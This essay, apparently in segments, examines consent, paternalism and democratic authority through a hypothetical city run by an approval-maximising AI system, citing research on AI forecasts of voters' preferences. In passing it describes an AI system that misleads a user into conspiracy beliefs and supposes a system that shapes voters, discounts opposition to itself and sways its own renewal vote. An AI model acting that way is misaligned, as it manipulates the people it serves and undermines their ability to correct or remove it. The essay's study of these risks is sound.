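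|---|---|---|
| Has no objection to transfusions | Yes | Permissible |
| Is terrified of needles | No | Permissible |
| Is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it | No | Morally problematic, and perhaps wrong |

The last two would both refuse, so predicting their answers can't explain why their cases differ. Enoch's explanation is that the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith, while the anxious patient may regard his fear as something to overcome. Treating her against her faith would attack who she is. Hypothetical consent matters here because it can show whether a treatment fits a person's deep commitments. Enoch calls this side of autonomy non-alienation.

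Hypothetical consent can't secure sovereignty, the side of autonomy that consists of having the last word. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but the decision is his, and what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. He thinks political authority is mainly a matter of sovereignty. A dictatorship that perfectly matched its subjects' commitments would still be a dictatorship, so he calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

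### Coming to welcome an intervention

The council's other claim, that Ivo will be glad of the cap in a year, seems better grounded because his later approval would be real. Gerald Dworkin suggested this idea in his essay *Paternalism*, but applied it to children. A parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will eventually see that the restriction was wise, so what matters is what the child will come to welcome.

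For adults, Gerald Dworkin looks for limited powers that fully rational people would agree to in advance, as insurance against their own ignorance and weakness. He has in mind decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, such as taking an addictive drug. He admits that a dispute about what rational people would accept may really be a dispute about values. For example, the council might think Ivo is irrational to prefer long weekends to good health, when he just ranks them differently than the council does.

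Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, tries to justify paternalism by actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, lists the kinds of consent Carter has in mind. The person can explicitly consent before or after the intervention, or she can be disposed to consent afterwards if asked or given relevant information. She can have this disposition without ever actually consenting, so counting it as consent reintroduces hypothetical consent.

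Later approval is also different from later consent. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a prankster who throws your bag into a river when, unknown to either of you, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. You may be glad that the bag is in the river and still demand payment for your ruined belongings. Chwang argues that consenting to what someone did means giving up the right to complain about it. Drivers in Stockholm could enjoy the quieter streets and still object that politicians had imposed the trial on them. A survey that measured only support for the charge would not detect this objection.

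An intervention can also be justified without later consent. Suppose the man at the damaged bridge knew about the damage and condemns the person who held him back. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that the interference was still justified if the rescuer couldn't have known that the man would object. The information available at the time justified the rescuer, so the man's later objection matters mainly for what others may do next.

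### Approval that an intervention produces

Brainwashing can make its victims approve of having been brainwashed. If later approval always justified what was done, anyone who could change people thoroughly enough could justify doing anything to them.

Chwang replies that the same problem affects consent given in advance. Consent is invalid if a surgeon brainwashes the patient into giving it, but nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. Chwang would exclude approval produced by bypassing a person's own reasoning, and leaves open which other causes to exclude. Ordinary upbringing also gives children many of the values they later use to judge that upbringing. And people can reason their way to approval from bad information, as Bob may have done by thinking carefully about the conspiracy theories the AI system showed him.

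Gerald Dworkin's wager suggests a condition that is easier to test, because a wager is something one can lose:

*Later approval supports an intervention only if the person would probably have withheld it had the intervention been bad for her.*

| Intervention | Would the person approve even if it were bad for them? | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander stops a man at a damaged bridge | No. If the bridge had been sound, he would have complained about the delay | Yes |
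| A scientist brainwashes people into approving | Yes, whatever the scientist had done | No |
| Parents send a child to school | Probably not. Adults often resent a cruel school | Yes, to some extent |
| An AI system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | Yes. He approves although his new beliefs are false | No |

To apply this condition to its shift rules, the city could introduce two schedules in randomly chosen workplaces, both with long weekends but one with shorter, safer shifts. If approval rose equally under both, although injuries were much more common with the longer shifts, the city could learn little from that approval about whether the longer shifts were good for people. Approval of Stockholm's congestion charge may also have risen regardless of its benefits, since support grew even among people who thought it didn't reduce congestion.

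The city can apply the condition only if it can measure what is bad for people without relying on their approval. Injury records can show that a schedule is dangerous, but no record can show whether free evenings are better than long weekends. The condition also excludes only approval that is poor evidence of a benefit, so approval can meet it even when the act wronged the person. In Van De Veer's example, which Chwang discusses, a gang knocks you out, which stops you from boarding a plane that later explodes. You are glad they did, and you would not be if the plane had landed safely, so your gladness meets the condition, but the gang still wronged you.

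Van De Veer also objects that people may die before they can give their later consent, which would make the morality of an intervention depend on luck. Chwang answers that a surgeon can be unlucky too, if someone deceives her into thinking a patient agreed to an operation. If we judge the surgeon by what she could reasonably expect, we should judge other interventions the same way. But Chwang acknowledges that the intervener's moral authority then comes from the justified expectation of consent rather than from the consent itself.

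On that view, a better forecasting system would give the council more authority over Ivo. But a patient whom a surgeon asks beforehand can prevent the operation by refusing, and Ivo has no such chance to prevent the cap if the council relies on a forecast of his answer next year.

### Forecasting citizens' answers

Researchers have already proposed using AI to make such forecasts. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one proposal, in which language models would serve as "digital twins" of citizens and predict how each person would vote on measures they had never considered. A government could use the predictions as information, for example to anticipate objections before it publishes a plan. It could also let the predicted votes decide whether the plan is adopted.

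Predicting a choice is different from inferring a value. A system might predict that the nurse will vote against a new bus timetable. It might also infer that she cares about getting home safely after a late shift. The city can check the prediction when she votes. The inference is harder to check, but it could help the city design a timetable she would like, and she could correct it if it were wrong.

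What a person would choose can conflict with what he values. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is deeply committed to his faith but would give in and ask for a blood transfusion if he were awake and facing death. A perfect prediction of his choice would favour the transfusion, even though his values count against it. Enoch has no confident verdict on this case. An AI system therefore can't serve people's deep commitments just by getting better at predicting what they would choose.

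Most tests of accuracy measure how well models predict people's choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well six models predicted Brazilians' choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the rival candidates for president. It compared them with a rule that predicts choices from political orientation alone. The models, which the researchers had trained further for this task, did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. In predicting which of Lula's policies left-wing participants chose, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models include LLaMA-2 and Falcon, which are now old, so current ones may do better.

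Whether 80% is good enough depends on the use. A system that made ten such choices for the nurse would get about two of them wrong. Forecasts for a whole city can be more reliable if the errors are random. Suppose 60% of residents want a policy and the system is right about 80% of the people on each side. It will predict that 56% want it:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

The forecast understates support but gets the majority right. Errors that lean in one direction are more dangerous, and there is evidence of them. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* cites research in South Korea that found simulated survey answers were reasonably accurate but gave too much weight to ideology on polarised issues.

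Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave three families of models the same pairs of policy proposals that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults had chosen between. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the models' choices. The models could reproduce the main political divisions but lost much of the variety in what people wanted. A city that relied on models to predict its residents' preferences would be most likely to overlook people whose views don't fit those divisions.

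A model may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on six national elections and found that they could sometimes predict voters' preferences better from a model's internal workings than from its answers. The improvement varied by party, country and model.

### The patient preference predictor

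Bioethicists have proposed a similar tool for hospitals. When a patient can't speak, relatives often have to guess what she would want. A patient preference predictor would estimate it from the choices of people who resemble her in age, health and other respects.

Critics object that this treats the patient as a member of a group rather than as an individual with her own reasons. Suppose that 95% of similar patients would accept a transfusion. If the predictor's data leave out religion, it will recommend one for a Christian Scientist too, even though her religious reason for refusing matters most in her case. Its overall accuracy will still be 95%.

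Relatives can also guess wrongly, and a model could instead learn from the patient's own messages and medical history. That would reduce such errors, but the designers would still have to decide whether to predict her choice or infer her values. On Enoch's account, either could help the doctor, because hypothetical consent can show whether a treatment fits the patient's commitments, and she isn't awake to decide for herself. Once she can, the doctor has to ask her.

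The city can't use the same defence for its fares. Its residents are awake, and it can ask them.

### Helping people discover a collective view

Prediction can make it easier to ask a whole population a complicated question. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the Habermas Machine, which DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts statements that the group might agree on, and other models predict how each person would rank them. The group then ranks the four most promising statements and writes criticisms of the winner, and the process repeats. People still judge the result, but the predictions save them from reading every draft.

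Revel and Pénigaud want to develop tools called AI Reflectors, which would question people about their views, offer opposing arguments, and summarise where a large group agrees and why it disagrees. Such a summary could reveal common ground that party politics had hidden, or show that officials had been asking the wrong question. Revel and Pénigaud compare these tools to a compass, which suggests directions without prescribing a route.

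They oppose using the summaries as binding decisions, partly because they think there is no single collective will to discover. Suppose seven residents rank three transport plans:

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If the plan with the most first choices wins, A wins. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, B wins with 9 points to A's 8. Even a system that predicted all seven rankings perfectly could not determine which plan the group wanted until someone chose a rule for combining them.

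Their other objections concern control. Voters can see that each person has one vote, but they can't follow how a language model weighs thousands of written opinions, so they can't give informed consent to the result. They also can't hold the model responsible for a bad decision. And if a government could claim to know exactly what the people want, it might silence its opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share.

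Some of this depends on current technology. Researchers may find ways to check that a system treats everyone's opinion equally, and people can already hold officials responsible for a decision to use it. Better tools wouldn't remove the danger of silencing opponents and could increase it, because people would find it harder to dispute a forecast that was nearly always right.

### If the forecast were never wrong

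In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a computer called Multivac selects one citizen each year for a short interview and then decides who should run the country. Suppose the city had an even better system, one that always predicted correctly how every resident would vote, and that the residents had already settled how to count the votes.

Ronald Dworkin's remark about the unconscious man suggests that the residents would lose nothing if the city cancelled the vote, since the result would be the same. His objection about the painting doesn't apply, because the forecast is about what people would choose under present conditions.

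But even if I knew for certain that you would sell me the painting for $100 today, I would be taking it without permission if I took it while you were at work and left the money on your table. This may be less bad than taking it from someone who would have refused, and Enoch agrees that hypothetical consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. He also mentions a colleague who would happily lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you borrowed the book without asking. You would not have the colleague's permission even if you were certain the answer would be yes.

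A vote works in the same way. When residents vote, they use their power to decide what the city may do, and the forecast shows only how they would have used it. The forecast could be excellent evidence for the welfare argument, but it can't establish the first premise of the authority argument, which is that people chose the arrangement.

Cancelling votes could also change what residents want. People often form their views because they have to vote, and during a campaign they hear arguments they would otherwise have missed. To predict the vote, the system would have to predict a campaign that never took place. And if residents knew that forecasts would always replace votes, many would have little reason to think about the question.

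A forecast can still justify acting when there is no time to ask people what they want. Suppose a bridge fails at midnight and the system has to reroute the first buses before anyone can vote. It should choose the route that residents would probably prefer, just as a doctor should give an unconscious patient the treatment that the patient would probably want. By the following week, the city can ask residents. If they want a different route, the city should change it, even if the system still predicts that they will come to like the one it chose.

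## What a majority vote can and cannot authorise

Suppose the city held a real vote on the charter instead of relying on a forecast. Of 100,000 voters, 60,000 agreed to let the AI system set fares, shift rules and household payments, and 40,000 voted against it. All 100,000 now live under the system's rules. Whether the 40,000 have any duty to follow those rules depends on what a majority vote can authorise.

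### Sixty to forty

A vote can be treated as a large survey of preferences. On this view, the referendum is good evidence that more residents preferred the charter to the old arrangement than the reverse. It is only rough evidence about welfare, because ballots don't record how much people care. If each yes voter gains a little and each no voter loses a lot, the charter can win and still leave residents worse off overall.

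A vote can also express consent, but only the 60,000 gave theirs, and the 40,000 refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy describes this as a major difficulty for anyone who bases democracy on self-government. If people govern themselves only when they freely choose the rules that bind them, self-government requires everyone to agree, which rarely happens on important matters.

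John Locke argued that people who consent to form a political society also consent to majority rule within it. That would cover the no voters if they had consented to join, but most people are born into a state. Locke thought they consent by enjoying its benefits. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, objects that people can enjoy benefits without realising they are consenting to anything, and that the point of requiring consent is to let them decide. Voting isn't consent to the result either, since the charter would have applied to the no voters even if they had stayed at home.

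If the vote binds the 40,000, it must do so for a reason that doesn't depend on their agreement. Many philosophers think a decision made by a fair procedure can have authority over everyone who had a share in making it, including those who lost.

### An equal say

Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, starts from the fact that people disagree about how to treat one another as equals, misjudge other people's interests and tend to favour their own. If one group imposed its view of equality on everyone, the rest would have reason to suspect that their interests counted for less, even if the group was right. Christiano thinks people need to be able to see that their society treats them as equals, which he calls public equality. An equal say in making the rules achieves this even when people disagree about them.

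Suppose Ivo, who voted against the charter, refuses to pay the new fares. His neighbours also have views about fares, and they accept rules they voted against. Ivo claims more control over their shared affairs than they have by exempting himself. Christiano describes doing this as "treating myself like a god or the others like children", in a passage that Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority* (2016) quotes. Ten explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that the duty to obey holds even if the majority is mistaken about what equality requires.

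Ivo might reply that he doesn't think he is superior to anyone and just can't afford the bus. But whatever his motive or his opinion of himself, he is setting aside a decision in which his neighbours had as much say as he did.

The argument also limits what a majority can do. Christiano holds that a vote has no authority if it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, or denies people an economic minimum, because the vote then destroys the equality that gave it authority. He imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. Christiano thinks this decision has no weight. If every democratic decision carried some weight, the harm to one person might not outweigh it. Similarly, the city's residents could not authorise the system to ignore night-shift workers' votes or to cut payments until some households went hungry.

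A group that always loses is another problem. Suppose the city holds ten votes, each of which splits 60 to 40. If a different, random 40% lost each time, only about 10 of the 100,000 voters would lose all ten:

$$100{,}000 \times 0.4^{10} \approx 10$$

If the city is divided into two fixed blocs, the same 40,000 people lose every vote. On Christiano's account, this undermines the majority's authority over them, even if the majority means well. A system that maximises approval could create such a minority even if nobody is hostile to its members. If residents of the outer districts are expensive to please, the system will gain more approval each year by spending the money elsewhere.

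### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund thinks fairness can't fully explain democratic authority. A coin toss is also fair, because everyone is equally unable to change the result, and it would save the cost of a campaign. Yet few people would accept a working-time rule that the city chose by coin toss. Estlund thinks this is because we expect voters to do better than chance.

Justifying majority rule by the quality of its decisions seems to invite rule by experts, who might decide better still. Estlund calls the inference from expertise to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs another basis. Estlund argues that its justification must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view.

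Some points of view, such as a racist's objection to political equality, don't qualify and so have no weight. But a mistaken point of view can still qualify. Estlund thinks that even if the pope knew God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. He concludes that democratic laws have authority because democracy does better than chance, and does best among the arrangements that every qualified point of view could accept. Someone whose taxes are somewhat too high may therefore still have to pay them.

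Estlund also tries to explain why the no voters are bound even if they withhold consent. Suppose you have helped a friend a great deal and now need help cleaning your garage. Estlund suggests that if it would be wrong for your friend to refuse to work under your direction, your friend has the same duty as if they had agreed, though you may not force them to help. He calls this "normative consent", and he thinks citizens would similarly be wrong to refuse the authority of a good democratic system.

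Enoch would probably be unconvinced, since he thinks hypothetical consent can't give anyone final authority over another person. Estlund's argument is better than a prediction of what Ivo will accept, because it depends on what Ivo ought to agree to. But the two sides of the referendum disagreed about whether residents ought to agree to an AI system.

Estlund's main model is a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong. *On Having an Equal Say* uses the same model to distinguish influence from power, since an expert witness may have a decisive effect on the verdict but only the jurors make it. The city could use its system as a witness by having it estimate the effects of each fare before the council votes, but under the charter the system decides the fare itself.

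Perhaps every qualified point of view could accept delegating some questions to the system. After five years of accurate estimates, a resident who insists that she can predict passenger numbers better than the system may be unreasonable. But if a resident thinks free evenings matter more than long weekends, the system's record can't settle whether she is right, so the case for delegating that decision is much weaker.

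Voters' ability to do better than chance also depends on whether they judge for themselves. In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet proved that many slightly reliable voters can be very reliable together. If each has a 51% chance of choosing the better of two options, and they judge independently, a majority of 1,000 voters will be right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 100,000 almost always. Estlund doesn't base his theory on this result, partly because real choices often have more than two options. But it shows how much accuracy a vote can lose when voters share an influence. If all 100,000 residents follow the same message from the system, and the message has a 51% chance of being right, the majority also has only a 51% chance of being right.

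### The market and the forum

Some theorists object to treating a vote as a report of preferences. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, thinks this confuses two kinds of choice. A shopper's choice of coat mainly affects the shopper, so nobody else needs to approve of the reasons for it. A voter chooses rules for other people too, and they may object if the voter's preferences come from spite, habit or conformity. Elster thinks politics has to create justice as well as remove inefficiency, and that adding up people's existing preferences is a poor way to create justice.

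Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion by describing when a democratic government may depart from the preferences people show as consumers. Ferejohn (1993), in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, quotes his three categories, which the city can illustrate:

| Reason to depart from private preferences | Example in the city |
|---|---|
| Citizens have made a collective judgment, such as an altruistic goal | Residents who always drive vote to pay for night buses |
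| Preferences have adapted to undue limits or unjust conditions | A poor district shows no interest in a clinic because it has never had one |
| A person's separate choices harm her over a lifetime | A worker accepts each extra shift but regrets the years of overwork |

The night buses are the easiest case, because the council can follow what residents voted for instead of what they buy, without deciding that residents are wrong about anything. The clinic and the extra shifts are harder, because someone has to judge that a person's preference is adapted or harmful, and making that judgment gives them power over that person.

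Elster anticipates the objection that, even if spiteful and adapted preferences are bad, people who want power would misuse any institution for removing them. He replies that a society can change preferences through public discussion, without censoring anyone. In a public debate, people can't easily defend a plan by saying that it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good. Over time, he suggests, they may come to care about the reasons they give.

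Elster himself has doubts about this process. If people adopt the views they express merely to avoid the discomfort of hypocrisy, their new preferences are no more autonomous than the fox's. Discussion also takes time. If only people with time to spare take part, they are likely to be more privileged than the rest of the population, and some will be there because they want power. Their conclusions could then govern people who had no time to take part, such as a nurse who works nights.

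Ferejohn describes a more practical worry, which he calls Burkean, that it is risky to let a coercive agency shape preferences. It is hard to know how a policy will change people's preferences, and politicians may be unwilling or unable to choose well even if they do know. But he adds that someone with this worry need not trust markets or social customs more than governments, since markets and customs shape preferences too.

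The city's fares and shift rules will also shape preferences, even if no one intends them to, but the city can keep the system from deciding which preferences to disregard. If the system could classify opposition to its own rules as an adapted preference, it could discount the views of the people most likely to vote it out. An elected council could make these judgments in public instead, and voters who disagreed could vote the council out.

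### When the winner helped to produce the vote

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that a state which claims authority over people must offer each of them an acceptable justification of its power. This requirement distinguishes a government from a group that successfully terrorises others, which can also keep order. Officials in ancient Sparta openly treated the enslaved Helots as enemies and declared war on them. The Spartans had power over the Helots but offered them nothing that could count as a justification.

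Williams's critical theory principle rules out a state meeting this demand by making people accept whatever it tells them. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains the problem as circular reasoning, because the power would be justified by an acceptance it had itself produced.

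Suppose the city votes in the fifth year on whether to renew the charter, and 56% vote yes. By then, the system has set prices, shifts and payments for five years. Williams's principle gives the city a reason to ask what led to the yes votes.

| Why a resident votes to renew | Does her acceptance count? |
|---|---|
| Her bus is now reliable | Yes. The system used its power to improve the service, and the better service is her reason |
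| She no longer wants evening buses because the fares put them out of reach | Probably not, if that is why she accepts the system |
| She believes a false message from the system about the old timetable | No |
| She fears that her household payment will stop if the charter ends | No, if the system or the city created that threat to win her vote |

The first row shows why "produced by" can't mean "caused by" in the broadest sense. If it did, no government could earn support by governing well. Williams himself says the difficulty is deciding what counts as produced by coercive power in the relevant sense.

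In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes Williams's counterfactual test of whether people would still accept their rulers' legitimacy if they were not subject to force. The city could approximate this test by keeping the council in charge of a few randomly chosen districts for five years. Suppose 49% of voters in those districts then want the system, compared with 56% in the rest of the city. The majority then depends on voters having lived under the system. That alone doesn't discredit it, because residents may have learned that the buses are better. The city would still have to find out which of the reasons in the table explain the difference. If the figures were 80% and 74%, the system would have a majority either way.

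Applied strictly, the principle would also condemn much that ordinary governments do. Almost every state forces children to attend school. Schools teach them to value their constitution, and many of those children approve of it as adults. Aytac uses indoctrination through compulsory schooling as an example of what Williams wants to exclude, but it would be strange to dismiss the political views of everyone who went to a compulsory school.

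An earlier version of the principle, which Aytac quotes from Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness*, is easier to satisfy. Under this version, a person who learns that someone's power is the sole reason she accepts a claim has no reason to go on accepting it. Someone who learned at school that courts should be independent may since have seen what happens when they are not, and so have grounds for the belief besides her schooling.

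Schools can also supply the grounds, as they did for Greta, who had never heard a serious case for mothers working full time. A good test of a school is therefore whether its pupils can hear opposing arguments and reject what they are taught without being punished. A civics class that reads the constitution's critics does much better on this test than one that expels pupils for quoting them.

Aytac also objects that Williams's principle excludes too much. Some citizens accept their state because its power over other people is part of their identity. A patriot might be proud of how firmly the state controls a neighbouring territory. Williams's principle would discount the patriot's acceptance because the state's power produces it, even though the state isn't dominating the patriot. Aytac concludes that the principle should exclude only acceptance that results from domination. Otherwise it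 sets a demanding standard for how people should form beliefs, when Williams wanted a minimal test of whether a state is more than successful force.

The revised principle would no longer apply to every change in taste that results from the city's rules. A liking for long weekends might be a by-product of the shifts rather than an instance of domination. But the people whose tastes change are required to work the shifts, so this case is closer to compulsory schooling than to the patriot's pride.

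An ordinary government also tries to influence the voters who will judge it, and may spend heavily just before an election. But it usually has organised opponents who want to replace it, and it can't adjust every fare and payment according to how voters respond. The city's system has no rival and learns from every survey. *On Having an Equal Say* argues that citizens need protections and resources against illicit influence for their power to decide to be more than nominal. Those protections have to be stronger the more closely a system can respond to voters.

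### What the residents approved

Even a vote free from such influence authorises only what was on the ballot. The city could have put three quite different questions to its residents:

| Kind of vote | Example | What remains for the system to decide |
|---|---|---|
| For a policy | Evening buses will cost €2 | How to carry it out |
| For an objective | Every district must be reachable at night | Which fares and routes achieve this, and at whose expense |
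| For a standing delegation | The system will set all fares until further notice | Nearly everything, including matters nobody has thought of yet |

A voter who approves the €2 fare knows what she will pay. If the fare turns out to be a bad idea, she can't say the system exceeded its instructions.

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes a version of voting for objectives in which the public defines values and priorities for AI policy and experts work out how to implement them. This uses people's time well, since most don't want to compare policy details such as bus routes. But people who agree on values often disagree about how to apply them. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?* cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which over 90% supported gender equality, freedom of speech and physical safety, among other principles. It also points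 out that everyone supports fairness in the abstract but people disagree sharply about what is fair in practice.

If 95% of residents voted for "fair fares", they would have authorised very little, because an AI system could justify charging everyone the same, charging by distance or charging by income. A vote for an objective does little to support a policy unless the objective rules out other policies that people might otherwise expect. "Every district reachable at night" does this, because residents can check whether the last bus comes.

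The charter sets an objective and gives the system standing authority to pursue it. The objective, "maximise approval", is unusually open-ended because it rules out no particular fare or shift pattern. Residents who voted for it couldn't know what they would get, since that depended on what they would later approve of. Their vote may still have given the system some authority, as people can choose an official without knowing every decision the official will make. But a way to end the arrangement matters most when people have voted without knowing what they would get.

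### Two candidates and a minister

Real voters have had a few chances to elect something like the city's system. In the British general election of 4 July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". People could discuss policies with an AI version of him online, and he promised to vote in Parliament according to policies that a panel of local people approved. He received 179 votes and came last. AI Steve was mainly a way to collect instructions for a human representative, so voting for it was quite different from voting for rule by AI.

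Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, the same year and promised to let a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) make the decisions. His proposal was much closer to a standing delegation. He received 327 votes in the primary on 20 August 2024 and was eliminated.

Albania went further without a vote on the question. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, to prevent corruption in government contracts. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it. Albanians had re-elected Rama's party that May, before Diella's appointment. Any authority Diella has comes through Rama and the parliament that supports his government, and Rama has to answer for what Diella does.

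The two candidacies are weak evidence about what voters think of AI in government, because both were minor candidates with little chance of winning whatever their platform. Surveys are better evidence. *What Do We Want From AI?* cites a Pew Research Center finding that few Americans support using AI to govern the country. It also warns that polls capture opinions at one moment, and that opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn about it.

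As with the redistribution experiments, support for an AI-designed rule doesn't show that people want an AI system to govern them, so a referendum would have to cover both the rule and who may change it.

### Leaving the arrangement

A right to repeal the charter does little if people can't use it, for example because the voting rule makes repeal too difficult. Suppose the charter remains in force until two-thirds of voters reject it. If 60% want to end it and 40% want to keep it, the 40% win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supermajority rules tend to favour the status quo, and here the status quo is a system that can influence the next vote. If the charter expired every five years unless a majority renewed it, its supporters would need to win a new majority each time.

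Voters also need a real alternative. After five years, the city may have dismissed its transport planners and left the data with the company that supplies the system. A vote against renewal would then mean weeks without buses, and many people who dislike the system would vote to keep it. The city could avoid this by employing a small team that can run the old timetable and pay households by a simple formula. Neither the system nor its supplier should write the ballot, which should let residents choose between several arrangements, such as the present system, the same system with a different objective, and a return to council control.

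Residents can't judge the system if they don't know why it acts as it does. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that government agencies increasingly use AI to make and carry out policy, while the legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court still assume human officials. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that government by algorithm can become illegitimate, even if the results are good, when people can no longer understand its decisions or take part in them.

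In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who govern with such systems owe explanations to the whole community, not just to the people a decision affects, because citizens have to be able to tell whether power is being used legitimately. Telling the nurse why her fare rose would not be enough. Voters would also need to know that the system had raised fares in the outer districts because complaints there reduced its approval the least.

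The city could follow Stockholm, where the congestion charge was not in force when residents voted on it. For several months before each renewal vote, the city could suspend the system's messages and adjustments and put the council in charge of fares. This would prevent last-minute gifts to voters and let people compare the two arrangements. It would not undo five years of changes in taste, so the city would still need the comparison districts.

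Some voters in the fifth year will have had no part in the original decision. A resident who was thirteen when the city adopted the charter is now eighteen and has spent her teenage years under the system's rules. On Christiano's argument, the first vote had authority because everyone had an equal say, but she had none. If the charter lasted indefinitely, the 60,000 people who voted for it would have more say over her adult life than she does. The city can give her a vote now, on a ballot that includes an option to end the system's control.
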